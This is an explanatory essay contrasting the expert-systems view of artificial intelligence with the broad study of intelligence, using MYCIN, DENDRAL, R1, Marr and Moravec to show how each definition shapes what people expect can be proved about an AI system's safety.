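# Is artificial intelligence expert systems or the study of all intelligence? How the definition affects what people expect to prove about AI

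## The basic terms: expert systems, intelligence research and proofs about programs

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to both a research field and the programs it produces, and people have used the term in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, AI is a set of rule-based programming techniques, especially *expert systems*, which encode what human specialists say they do. In the broad sense, AI is the study of the principles of natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, movement, language and learning as well as reasoning.

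The choice of definition can affect how people answer when asked whether engineers could prove an AI system safe before using it. Suppose one person pictures a few hundred if-then rules, which a patient reader could go through line by line, and thinks a proof sounds feasible. Another pictures a robot that watches the street through a camera and learned what a street looks like from millions of photographs, and cannot see what the proof would be about. They may agree about proof but have different machines in mind. To tell whether one machine would be easier to prove safe than the other, we need to know how each works and what a proof about a program establishes.

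### How an expert system works

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions in one field, such as chemistry or infectious disease, from rules and facts that human specialists supply. Gevarter (1982), in *An Overview of Expert Systems*, described how these systems are usually built. Developers interview specialists for weeks or months and write down what they learn, typically as hundreds of rules, which form the knowledge base. An inference engine applies the rules to the facts of the current case, which the system stores in a working memory. Because the rules are separate from the engine, developers can change what the system concludes by adding or deleting a rule.

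Many of the rules are heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but don't guarantee a correct result. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a 1984 chapter by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, illustrates the difference between a heuristic and an algorithm with a safe that has three dials. Trying every combination is an algorithm because it must eventually open the safe. Listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is much quicker but may fail. Buchanan and Shortliffe argue that few problems in medicine have algorithms that are both practical and valid, so doctors have to reason with judgmental rules.

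The program in the chapter's title, MYCIN, advised doctors on bacterial infections. A team at Stanford University began it in 1972. Two of its rules, slightly simplified, show how a chain of reasoning forms:

- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then it probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (certainty 0.8).
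- Rule 003: if the blood sample came from a sterile source, and the organism matches a known member of its family in how it responds to air, then it is probably that member (certainty 0.9).

Rule 037 concludes the family, which Rule 003 requires to conclude an identity. MYCIN mostly worked through such chains backwards. Its goal was to identify the organism, so the engine looked for rules that could conclude an identity and found Rule 003, which requires the family. It then looked for rules that could conclude a family and found Rule 037, which requires a fact about where the patient caught the infection. No rule could supply that fact, so the program asked the doctor. Other systems chain forwards, starting from the known facts and applying whichever rules those facts satisfy.

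The chain of rules also served as the explanation. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the doctor types WHY in response to the question about the hospital. The program prints Rule 037 and marks which of its conditions already hold. A second WHY brings up Rule 003, the reason the program needs the family. The doctor can also type HOW beside any condition. For the oxygen condition, the program cites another rule, and for the gram stain it prints "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor had answered. A user could therefore trace a conclusion back to the rules and facts behind it. This helps anyone checking the system, but it does not make the conclusion correct, because a rule in the trace may itself be bad medicine.

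### The rest of the field, and a few dates

A doctor had to examine the patient and the microscope slide, then type the stain into MYCIN. Much of the rest of AI research concerns the abilities the doctor contributed. Computer vision tries to identify what is in an image and where. Research on speech and language covers turning sound into words, working out what sentences mean and producing new ones. Robotics combines perception with movement. Planning looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Gevarter (1984) pointed out in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that some planning problems have no human expert to interview. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples or experience rather than from rules written by hand.

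*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name. It proposed that ten researchers spend two months of the following summer studying topics including language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction and self-improvement. Expert systems grew out of DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of chemical compounds. Prototypes including MYCIN followed in the 1970s, and expert systems boomed commercially in the 1980s. By 1984 the computer maker DEC was reporting savings of some 20 million dollars a year from R1, an expert system that configured its computers, and Gevarter had written that AI had "gone commercial". Since the 2010s, systems that learn from data have dominated the field.

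### What a proof about a program establishes

The statement to be proved about a program comes from its specification, a precise description, separate from the program, of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, stressed that a specification expresses the purpose of a program without giving a method for achieving it. One of their examples is the whole-number square root. The input is a whole number n, zero or greater, and the output must be a whole number z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For n = 10, the only acceptable output is 3, but the condition doesn't give a method for finding it.

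Specifications of this kind have two parts. An input condition P picks out the inputs the program has to handle, and an output condition Q relates each input to its acceptable outputs. If f(x) stands for the program's output on input x, the program is correct when the following holds:

> For every input x satisfying P(x), the output f(x) satisfies Q(x, f(x)).

For a program that sorts lists of numbers, P(x) requires only that x is a list of numbers. Q requires that the output is in order and that it is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct, because an empty list is in order. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter with proofs that a computer can check, states all of Q in one line, after defining "in order" in three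 cases: an empty list is in order, a list with one element is in order, and a longer list is in order if each element is no greater than the next.

The program in that chapter takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof follows the same steps. It shows that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list ordered and neither loses nor duplicates anything. It then argues by induction, starting from the empty list, that the program works for lists of any length, so the result covers infinitely many lists rather than only those someone has tested.

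*Verification* means showing, by proof or by exhaustive check, that a program meets its specification. *Validation* means finding out whether the specification and the program do what people need. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes two questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm used in 1984 to explain the difference: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Suppose a shop sorts its list of customer numbers so it can send each customer one letter, but some customers appear twice. The verified sorting program keeps both entries, as its specification requires, so those customers get two letters. The proof is sound, but the program fails validation because the shop needed the duplicates removed.

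A *provable design* is one that lets engineers prove, before the system is used, that it meets a stated specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sets much the same goal for AI and lists what a verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The tool reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool usually gives a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. The environment hardly matters for sorting, but for a car it includes the road, the weather and other people.

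### Three questions about proof

When someone claims that a system can or cannot have a safety proof, the claim may concern any of three questions:

1. Can anyone write Q down?
2. Can anyone find the proof?
3. Is Q what people want?

For sorting, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, though the shop's duplicate letters show how the third can still go wrong. The answer to the second depends partly on the wording of Q. "In order" could also mean that, for any two positions in the list, the number at the earlier position is less than or equal to the number at the later one. This is equivalent to comparing neighbours, but it makes the proof harder. Software Foundations rates the difficulty of its exercises in stars, and the step about insertion goes from three stars to five with this wording.

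For other programs, Q is easy to write but the proof may be far beyond what we can do. "This chess program never loses when it plays White" is a clear property, but checking it directly means following every reply open to the opponent. If a player has about 30 choices at each turn, even a short game of ten turns has 30 to the power of 10 possible sequences, or roughly 590 trillion. The problem is *tractable*, meaning solvable with the time, computing power and knowledge available, only if somebody finds a shortcut. Better algorithms and faster machines can make such a proof possible, but they don't help with the first question, because there is nothing to prove until someone has written Q.

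### A pedestrian detector

A self-driving car that must not hit people shows how the first question can fail before the second arises. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reduces such a car to two components. A detector, which has learned from examples, reports pedestrians in camera images. A braking controller, which programmers wrote in the ordinary way, applies the brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance, and its Q is as easy to state as that rule.

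One would like to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian in every image, whatever the weather or camera angle. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) tried to write this as a correctness statement and found that they could specify neither P(x) nor Q(x, f(x)). The input x is a grid of pixel values, and P(x) should restrict it to scenes a car might meet. Any grid of values counts as an image, but very few look like anything, and nobody can describe which ones do. Q(x, f(x)) should require that f(x) lists all the pedestrians in x. Stating that in terms of pixels requires an exact rule for where the pedestrians are, and such a rule would already be a perfect detector.

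Checking that a list is in order is much simpler than sorting it, so Q can be short and obviously right even if the sorting program is long and clever. The detector has no such simple check, because confirming that an image contains no overlooked pedestrian requires detecting pedestrians. The Dartmouth proposal made a similar distinction in 1955, when it called a problem well-defined if there was a mechanical way to test whether a proposed answer was valid.

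*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) objects to defining a pedestrian as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head, because "leg" and "head" are no easier to specify in pixels than "pedestrian". Engineers mostly leave the word undefined. For example, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) includes a requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions under a listed set of conditions. That is good enough for testing, because a person can mark the pedestrians in each test image, but a proof can't rely on a person to do this.

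Engineers can discover that a detector is bad without having a Q. Bennaceur and colleagues searched a driving simulator for scenes in which their car failed to brake as it should. They found failures with children, who look small in the image, with people crossing from left to right, and in poor weather. The researchers treated extreme fog differently, as a sign that they had not set tight enough limits on the car's operating conditions. Whether a crash in fog counts against the detector therefore depends on how people define P.

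This difficulty is limited to the car's perception module. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) observed in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that the rest of the car is a classical control system, for which engineers have plenty of methods of proof. Those methods would apply if perception were perfect or had reasonable error bounds. Seshia and colleagues proposed writing a specification for the vehicle instead of the detector, requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That requirement is far easier to make precise, though a proof of it still has to deal with what the camera feeds into the system.

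The argument about pixels applies whether or not the detector was built with machine learning. A detector made of hand-written if-then rules about edges and shapes would lack a Q for the same reason. Medical rules have a similar problem. A stain, a shape and a note about the hospital are not enough to identify a patient's bacterium with certainty, which is why MYCIN's rules include figures such as 0.8. A specification for MYCIN could not simply require the right organism for every set of answers a doctor might type in, so someone would have to decide what to require instead.

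## The view that AI means rule-based expert programs

The best case for treating AI as rule-based expert programs came from the people who built them, above all Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson introduced him as "the father of expert systems" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007). In a Stanford grant document from around 1980, Feigenbaum defined AI as "the computer science of symbolic representations of knowledge and symbolic inference". An expert system fits this definition exactly, since its rules represent the knowledge and its engine does the inference, but a camera image or a robot's grip is much harder to fit.

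In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) divided AI researchers into those who build intelligent programs and those who model human thought. He wrote about the first group, which he thought was by far the larger. He called his own craft "knowledge engineering" and AI its parent science. His position was narrow mainly because of where he thought a program's competence comes from.

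### Knowledge before reasoning

In the 1950s many researchers hoped to find reasoning methods that would work on any problem. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and colleagues described in 1960, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and chose steps to reduce the difference. Gevarter wrote that suitable steps were hard to find for all but trivial problems, and that harder problems soon took too much time and memory.

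Feigenbaum concluded from how people solve problems that a program's competence comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from the power of its inference method. In his words, "in the knowledge is the power". Human beings are the best general problem solvers we know, yet they perform weakly outside their own specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or in reading chemical spectra. If general reasoning ability produced expertise, we would expect skill to carry over between fields far more than it does.

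PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, was his newest evidence. His group took MYCIN's inference engine, removed the rules about infections and put in 55 rules from a lung specialist in San Francisco. They worked out the rules from 100 patients' cases, then compared the program's diagnoses with an expert's on 150 others. Agreement ranged from about 90% to 100%, depending on the disease and on how closely the diagnoses had to match on severity. The project took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

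Replacing the rules turned a program that advised on infections into PUFF, which advised on lung disease, as one would expect if a program's performance depends mostly on its knowledge. But in both cases people and instruments had already described the patient in words and numbers, so PUFF could not show how well the same inference engine would handle a photograph.

Feigenbaum thought that collecting the knowledge was hard because specialists know more than they are aware of knowing. Much of this knowledge consists of "good guesses" and "good practice", which no textbook records. Specialists who can't list their rules can still say what is wrong with a particular diagnosis, so the knowledge engineer works through many specific cases and writes down each rule that emerges.

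Defining AI as rule-based expert programs made it look tractable. A project to interpret lung tests has an obvious scope, whereas nobody could say how much a program must know to count as intelligent. The developers choose a bounded field, collect rules, test them on new cases, fix the rules that produced wrong answers, and stop when specialists approve the output.

### How well the programs worked

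DENDRAL proposed structures for compounds, which were diagrams of which atoms bond to which. A chemist supplied readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures them. The program first searched the readings for signs of particular groups of atoms. It then generated candidate structures that contained those groups and satisfied any constraints the chemist had added. Finally, it predicted the readings each candidate would produce and ranked the candidates by how well these matched the real ones.

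One of Feigenbaum's examples shows how much a little more knowledge could help. For a compound with 20 carbon atoms, the rules about mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million plausible structures. When the team added some simple rules for interpreting readings from a second instrument, which measures nuclear magnetic resonance, only one candidate remained, and it was correct. Feigenbaum reported that the same thing happened in dozens of later analyses. But when the program worked from instrument readings, it rivalled human experts only on the few families of molecules for which it had specialist rules, where it was usually faster and more accurate than they were.

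Part of DENDRAL, one of the showpieces of rule-based AI, also had a mathematical proof behind it. The proof showed that the algorithm that generated structures could produce every arrangement of atoms that the rules of bonding allow, without repeating any. This was possible to prove because chemists can specify exactly which arrangements are legal. The proof did not cover the ranking, which relied on heuristic measures of how well a candidate fitted the data, or the constraints that cut down the list. A mistaken constraint could remove the right structure before the ranking began.

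Feigenbaum's group also accepted rules that did not come from interviews. They saw collecting knowledge as the bottleneck, so they wrote a second program, META-DENDRAL, which inferred rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. Experts judged its rules excellent for one family of compounds that chemists had not fully worked out.

MYCIN's evaluators had to decide what a good answer was. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the drugs it chose for meningitis when the laboratory had not yet identified the cause. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from hospital records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same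 written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

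| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

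MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. Its 65% also doesn't mean it was wrong a third of the time, because the evaluators disagreed with each other. In one case it prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the evaluators did, but the other four also wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues said they had designed their method for clinical decisions with no clear right or wrong choice.

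A program could pass the test in the last column by prescribing every available antibiotic, although the test seems more objective because the laboratory eventually identified the organism in each case. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A useful specification would also have to limit unnecessary drugs, and the evaluators disagreed about what that limit should be.

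Experts also decided when R1 was ready for use. R1, later better known as XCON, took a customer's order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any parts the customer had forgotten, and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything went. A typical order had about 90 components, out of 420 that DEC supported. DEC had earlier tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs.

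In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recounted how he built it. By April 1979 he had a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. DEC then wanted a version by the end of September that would configure at least 75% of its orders correctly and be easy to correct on the rest. He showed the program's output to people who did the job, and each objection led to new rules. By the deadline the program had about 750 rules. He was surprised that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

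That autumn six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, most of them in details that human configurers never worked out. McDermott and a DEC engineer fixed the faults, R1 configured the orders correctly on a second run, and the experts recommended putting it into regular use. McDermott (1980) wrote in *R1* that by June 1980 the program had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration, and had configured more than 500 orders since January. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, it had configured 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, though keeping it working took expensive rewriting.

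McDermott thought he was lucky to have started with the VAX. He had nearly chosen DEC's PDP-11 range, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how to combine them. If he had, he wrote, DEC would probably never have adopted R1. The method worked well on the VAX partly because the VAX already had fairly exact rules for combining components.

### Expert rules and hard search problems

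R1 also shows why people connected expert knowledge with search. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and at each step an average of three rules might come next. With three choices at each of 1,000 steps, the number of possible sequences would be 478 digits long. R1 almost never had to explore them, because its rules had enough conditions to pick out an acceptable next step.

Some writers defined the field this way. Sigillito (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence Research at the APL Research Center*, quoted a textbook by Elaine Rich that described AI as techniques for solving "exponentially hard problems in polynomial time" by using knowledge of the subject. In a polynomial-time method, the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For instance, inverting a 100 by 100 table of numbers takes about 100³ operations, or a thousandth of a second at a billion operations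 a second.

Sigillito's example of a hard problem was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip that visits each of N cities once. Trying every route means considering (N − 1)! routes, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N − 1. For 100 cities that is about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁵, which would take the same computer roughly 10¹³⁹ years. Cleverer exact methods need far fewer steps, but the example shows why a shortcut is appealing. One such shortcut, or heuristic, is to always go to the nearest unvisited city, which produces a route almost at once.

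The heuristic's route may not be the shortest, however. Sigillito said that heuristics give acceptable but possibly suboptimal solutions in an acceptable time. Strictly speaking, then, the polynomial-time heuristic solves an easier problem than the original, one in which any reasonably short route will do. In the terms of the previous section, the output condition Q has changed. It is still easy to check that the route visits every city once, but checking that no shorter route exists is much harder.

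Some problems allow a full check even when the method is guesswork. Sigillito described a program that finds the integral of 1/(1 + x³) by following rules of thumb. One rule suggests factoring the denominator, and another suggests splitting the result into simpler fractions:

> 1/(1 + x³) = ⅓ · [1/(x + 1) + (2 − x)/(x² − x + 1)]

The program can then deal with each fraction separately. Neither rule guarantees progress on the next integral. This doesn't matter much here, because once the program has an answer, anyone can easily check it exactly by differentiating it and seeing whether the original expression comes back.

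Hard search also occurs outside expert systems. Sigillito admitted that Rich's definition would also describe operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as scheduling. He included vision and robotics in his list of AI's main areas, but he believed that the excitement about AI at the time came from the success of expert systems on difficult practical problems.

### What people meant by AI in the 1980s

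That excitement was easy to see at the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. In *The State of the Art*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) reported more than 3,000 visitors, two thirds of them from outside universities, compared with about 800 at the first convention four years earlier. Scientists gave papers on vision and language while salesmen in the exhibition hall demonstrated tools for building expert systems. One brochure carried the line "We've built a better brain" and the claim that expert systems don't get sick, resign or retire early. Johnson was less impressed, and described the knowledge in most of these programs as long lists of ready-made if-then rules from interviews with experts.

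A museum exhibit in the mid-1980s gave visitors a similar picture. Its text, which survives as the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, described expert systems as programs that store their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of IF-THEN rules. Visitors could haggle with one program over a box of strawberries or ask another to recommend a wine. The wall panels described industrial systems, including one that Campbell Soup used to find faults in the cookers that sterilise its cans. That program identified a particular valve as faulty if the valve was not open, the temperature was off in a certain way and the air signals were correct.

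Gevarter's overview for NASA called expert systems perhaps the "hottest" topic in AI, but treated vision, language and planning as separate areas of equal standing. Britain's Alvey research programme replaced the term "AI" with "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems". Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that the flamboyance of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped create unrealistic expectations.

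Sloman (1989) complained in *Is there a definition of AI?*, a post to the online discussion group comp.ai, that people who know nothing about vision, speech or robotics often define AI as if it were all expert systems. Five days later Clifford Johnson, at Stanford, posted a footnote from his document about launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, and asked for criticism.

Clifford Johnson thought "artificial intelligence" was just a long name for computers. But he wrote that data-processing professionals especially associated the term with software built from large lists of "IF x THEN y" rules. He pointed out that all programs contain some such rules, and that AI software is logically no different from other software at the machine level. He also noticed that people used the term more often when the rules were rough guesses than when they were precise and scientific. He compared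 the work of such programs to assembling a jigsaw in which some pieces are bent, repainted or missing, so one can only look for the most likely fit. His examples were medical diagnosis and missile warning.

One man's footnote is weak evidence of how a whole profession used the term. But he was describing the usage rather than recommending it, and his description matches what the salesmen and the museum were telling the public.

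### Readable rules without guarantees

Someone who pictures AI as a list of rules has good reason to expect that people can check it. Feigenbaum described MYCIN as an experiment in building a "see-through system", one that a specialist could understand after a few minutes' introduction. He wanted each rule to be a piece of knowledge that made sense to the specialist on its own. A doctor could then check the medical content of each rule separately, while a programmer verified the inference engine, which stays the same when the rules change.

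Repairs also looked simple. When R1 made a mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible, asked an expert what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed it or split it in two. Gevarter contrasted this with conventional programs, which mix knowledge and control, so a programmer has to consider how a change in one place will affect all the others.

There were already signs that reading the rules one by one might not be enough. PUFF's rules sometimes led logically to wrong diagnoses that surprised its specialist. When two of R1's rules fitted the same situation, the engine generally applied the more specific one, so adding a rule could stop an older one from firing.

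This view of AI also gives people a reason to expect no proof at all. If the rules are rules of thumb, a program that follows them perfectly will sometimes be wrong. Comparing AI with conventional programming, Gevarter lists "correct answers required" for conventional programs but says that some incorrect answers are often tolerable in AI. DEC was willing to accept a program that got three out of four orders right, provided that its errors were easy to fix, although that error rate would not be acceptable in a sorting program.

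These two expectations can both be reasonable because they are about different statements. MYCIN's Rule 037 concludes that the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. A programmer might well prove that MYCIN always draws this conclusion when the rule's conditions hold. The proof would not show whether a particular patient's organism does belong to that family, which is a medical question.

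## The view that AI is the study of all intelligence, including seeing and moving

MYCIN needed a doctor to look at the slide, so anyone who defines AI by programs like MYCIN leaves out seeing. Aaron Sloman criticized such definitions in only a few lines of his comp.ai post of 6 August 1989, much of which discusses two definitions by people who knew the field well. Sloman, a philosopher who had taken up AI research at the University of Sussex, had reworked the post from one he wrote in 1985.

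### Sloman's definition

Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, called AI the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Elaine Rich, in her 1983 textbook, called it the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. Sloman objected mainly that both definitions describe what a machine does and ignore how it does it. We take it as a sign of intelligence when a very young child does a simple sum, but not when a calculator does. An extremely fast computer could produce almost any behaviour we would call intelligent just by looking up ready-made answers in an enormous table.

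He also thought the definitions made AI sound like a branch of engineering. Much of the research concerned general principles that might equally help someone build a machine or explain how people or squirrels work. He therefore considered "artificial" a misnomer and would have preferred a name like "cognitive science", though he admitted it was too late to change.

Sloman's own definition starts from two conditions for intelligence. The first is that a system can use structured symbols, such as sentences or the states of a network, in many roles, such as representing facts, goals, plans or strategies, and can build new structures when it needs them, limited only by practical matters such as memory. The second is that the system is "productively lazy", meaning that it uses this information to achieve its goals with as little effort as possible. This can involve developing a fast, unintelligent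 routine for a frequent job, as people do when they learn the multiplication tables. Sloman thought that various kinds of learning would follow from this laziness, so he did not list learning as a separate condition.

Sloman defined AI as the study of the principles that help us explain or design intelligent systems. These include existing systems, such as people and animals, and possible ones, such as machines nobody has built yet and organisms that might one day evolve. His definition also included neural networks. He expected researchers to revise the definition as they learned more about intelligence.

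A proof that a system meets its specification can't show that it is intelligent in Sloman's sense, because a specification made of P and Q covers what a program outputs for each input, while Sloman's conditions are about how a system arrives at its output. For example, anyone can check the 144 entries in a table of products up to 12 × 12, and a child who works out each product meets the same specification as the table. We also can't infer from a system's intelligence whether anyone can write a specification for its task.

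### Observation, theory and engineering

The broad definition covers several kinds of work, each with its own standard of success. In *AI and the study of mind*, Sloman (2002) said that the field had had two motives from its earliest days, to make useful things and to explain what already exists and what could exist. He denied that AI was a branch of computer science, and said that it uses computer science roughly as physics uses mathematics.

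The empirical part of AI studies natural intelligence. In 1990 Hal Mueller, who worked in a wildlife department at Texas A&M University, described on comp.ai how his group modelled the reasoning of animals. It annoyed him that he could no longer watch himself solve a problem and put the method into a program, because "you can't ask an elk or a mountain lion" what it is thinking. His group had to compare the models' behaviour with experimenters' observations of animals. Even if a program like his met its specification perfectly, it could still be wrong about elk, and only observing elk would show whether it was.

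The theoretical part compares possible designs and their trade-offs, and mathematical proof is better suited to it. Looking up a product in a table takes one step, but a table for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. The method children learn at school needs only about a hundred single-digit multiplications for any such pair, plus some additions. We can establish this without observing a brain. The practical part of AI produces systems for people to use, and R1's experts judged the program by whether it configured computers correctly.

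Someone who wants a machine to see as people do needs to study what human vision does before writing a specification. In his 2002 talk, Sloman attributed the field's early over-optimism partly to its being too easy to assume we already knew what humans could do. He called vision perhaps the hardest problem in AI, and thought part of the difficulty was understanding what human and animal vision achieves. One of his examples was the Necker cube, a flat line drawing of a cube that people see first from one angle and then from another. Whoever writes Q for a vision program has to decide whether the program must find one particular reading, either one, or both.

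### Marr's two types of theory

David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a stricter idea of what the science should produce. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*, separated the theory of a computation, which covers what it computes and why, from the algorithm, which covers how. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. For N measurements x₀ to x_(N−1), the strength of frequency number k is:

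> X_k = the sum, over n from 0 to N − 1, of x_n · e^(−2πikn/N)

Computing X_k directly for every k takes N² multiplications, or about a million for 1,024 measurements. The Fast Fourier Transform rearranges the work to get the same results in on the order of N log₂ N steps, about 10,000 in this case. Optical equipment can also compute the same X_k using light.

A problem that divides neatly in this way has what Marr called a Type 1 theory. He thought that such a theory, like a result in mathematics, never has to be found again once it is found. It also makes proof easier, because the formula can serve as Q, and a programmer can then prove that the fast method agrees with it for every list of measurements, apart from rounding errors.

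Marr warned that some problems may have only a Type 2 theory, because they are solved by many processes acting at once whose interaction "is its own simplest description". His candidate was protein folding, in which a long chain of amino acids flaps about until it settles into a shape. Only a few of the forces on the chain matter at each moment, but those few are decisive, and different ones may matter a moment later. A simplified theory will probably go wrong because it has to ignore some of the forces. The most promising work at the time simulated the whole process in detail.

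A Type 2 theory gives a programmer no shorter statement of the computation to check the program against. A proof could show that the code runs all the processes as designed, but this would be like proving that MYCIN applies Rule 037 whenever its conditions hold. Marr said that people should judge such a program by its performance, since its only virtue might be that it works. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, wanted to judge all AI programs that way, whether or not they fitted anyone's theory of intelligence.

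Marr's types classify solutions, so a Type 2 problem can still have a clear specification even though it lacks a compact solution. He noted that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly explains how to play it. Predicting a protein's shape also has a clear goal, because laboratories can measure the shape the protein really takes. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network, predicted many such shapes almost as accurately as experiments measure them. Biologists trust it because its predictions match measured proteins, although no one has proved that its next prediction will be right.

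Researchers usually can't tell in advance which type of theory a problem has. A Type 1 theory may exist even if they fail to find it, perhaps because it is hidden by the many small decisions that go into a large program. Marr thought vision contained both types. He considered one method for working out an object's shape from its shading to be Type 1. But separating an object from its background might depend on many unrelated facts about how matter holds together, which researchers would have to sort out one by one.

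A compact theory can also be wrong. Bela Julesz, who studied how people see textures, had proposed that we can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics of their brightness. He then found textures that differ in these statistics but look the same to people. Suppose a programmer had written a program that separates textures exactly when these statistics differ, and had proved that it does. The proof would still be valid after Julesz's discovery, but the program would not be a correct model of human vision. Marr preferred his own messier Type 2 account, which he hoped would identify the statistical differences people can see.

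Feigenbaum went to specialists with rare skills, but Marr wanted to begin with things that everyone does fluently and without thinking, because he could not see how we could be so reliable at them without a sound underlying method. He thought mental arithmetic and chess were poor places to start. He also dismissed work on production systems, the if-then rule programs that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used as models of human thought, because it studied a mechanism before anyone had identified the problem the mechanism was meant to solve.

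### Why a child's abilities looked harder than a doctor's

Interviews reveal little about these fluent abilities. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, observed that people can tell us very little about how their own vision works, perhaps because it is too fast and automatic to notice. Feigenbaum's specialists could at least say what was wrong with a particular diagnosis, but someone who sees a cup can name it without being able to tell a programmer how they found its edge.

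Researchers discovered how hard seeing and moving are when they connected cameras and mechanical arms to their programs. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Moravec (1991) recalled that the programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs did much worse than a six-month-old baby, taking hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failing. By 1991 his university, Carnegie Mellon, had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but the best machine roboticists could offer for moving the pieces was complex and unreliable.

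Early robots were very slow. Around 1972, Freddy, a robot in Edinburgh, needed at least ten minutes to find the edges in a picture of a cup and saucer, according to Sloman's talk. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, which used a television camera to find its way around obstacles. It moved a metre at a time and took about 15 minutes to work out each move, so crossing a large room took about five hours and drained its batteries.

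Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very good at both. We don't notice how impressive this is because everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought we were not very good at it and had seemed good only because, until recently, we had no competition.

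He also tried to quantify the difference. He compared the nerve cells in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer programs that did the same job, and estimated that matching a retina would take a billion calculations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. The first figure at least compares cells and programs that do the same job, but the second assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, which nobody knew.

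Allen Newell disputed this contrast. In a 1983 chapter on the history of AI, he called it a "myth" that the higher reasoning functions were relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult. Moravec's comparison relied on a few kinds of reasoning, mostly games, theorems and calculus, where the facts are given in a tidy form. Moravec acknowledged that the reasoning programs had no common sense, and said a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

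Moravec wrote in 1984 that programs for roving robots are harder to get right than most, because a robot that wanders freely will eventually meet a situation its programmer did not plan for. He imagined telling a robot called Uranus to go to the third door along a corridor and fetch a cup. Posters and poor lighting keep its door recogniser from detecting the second door, so Uranus counts the fourth door as the third. It heads through that door into a stairwell, and a separate process that detects drops has to stop it.

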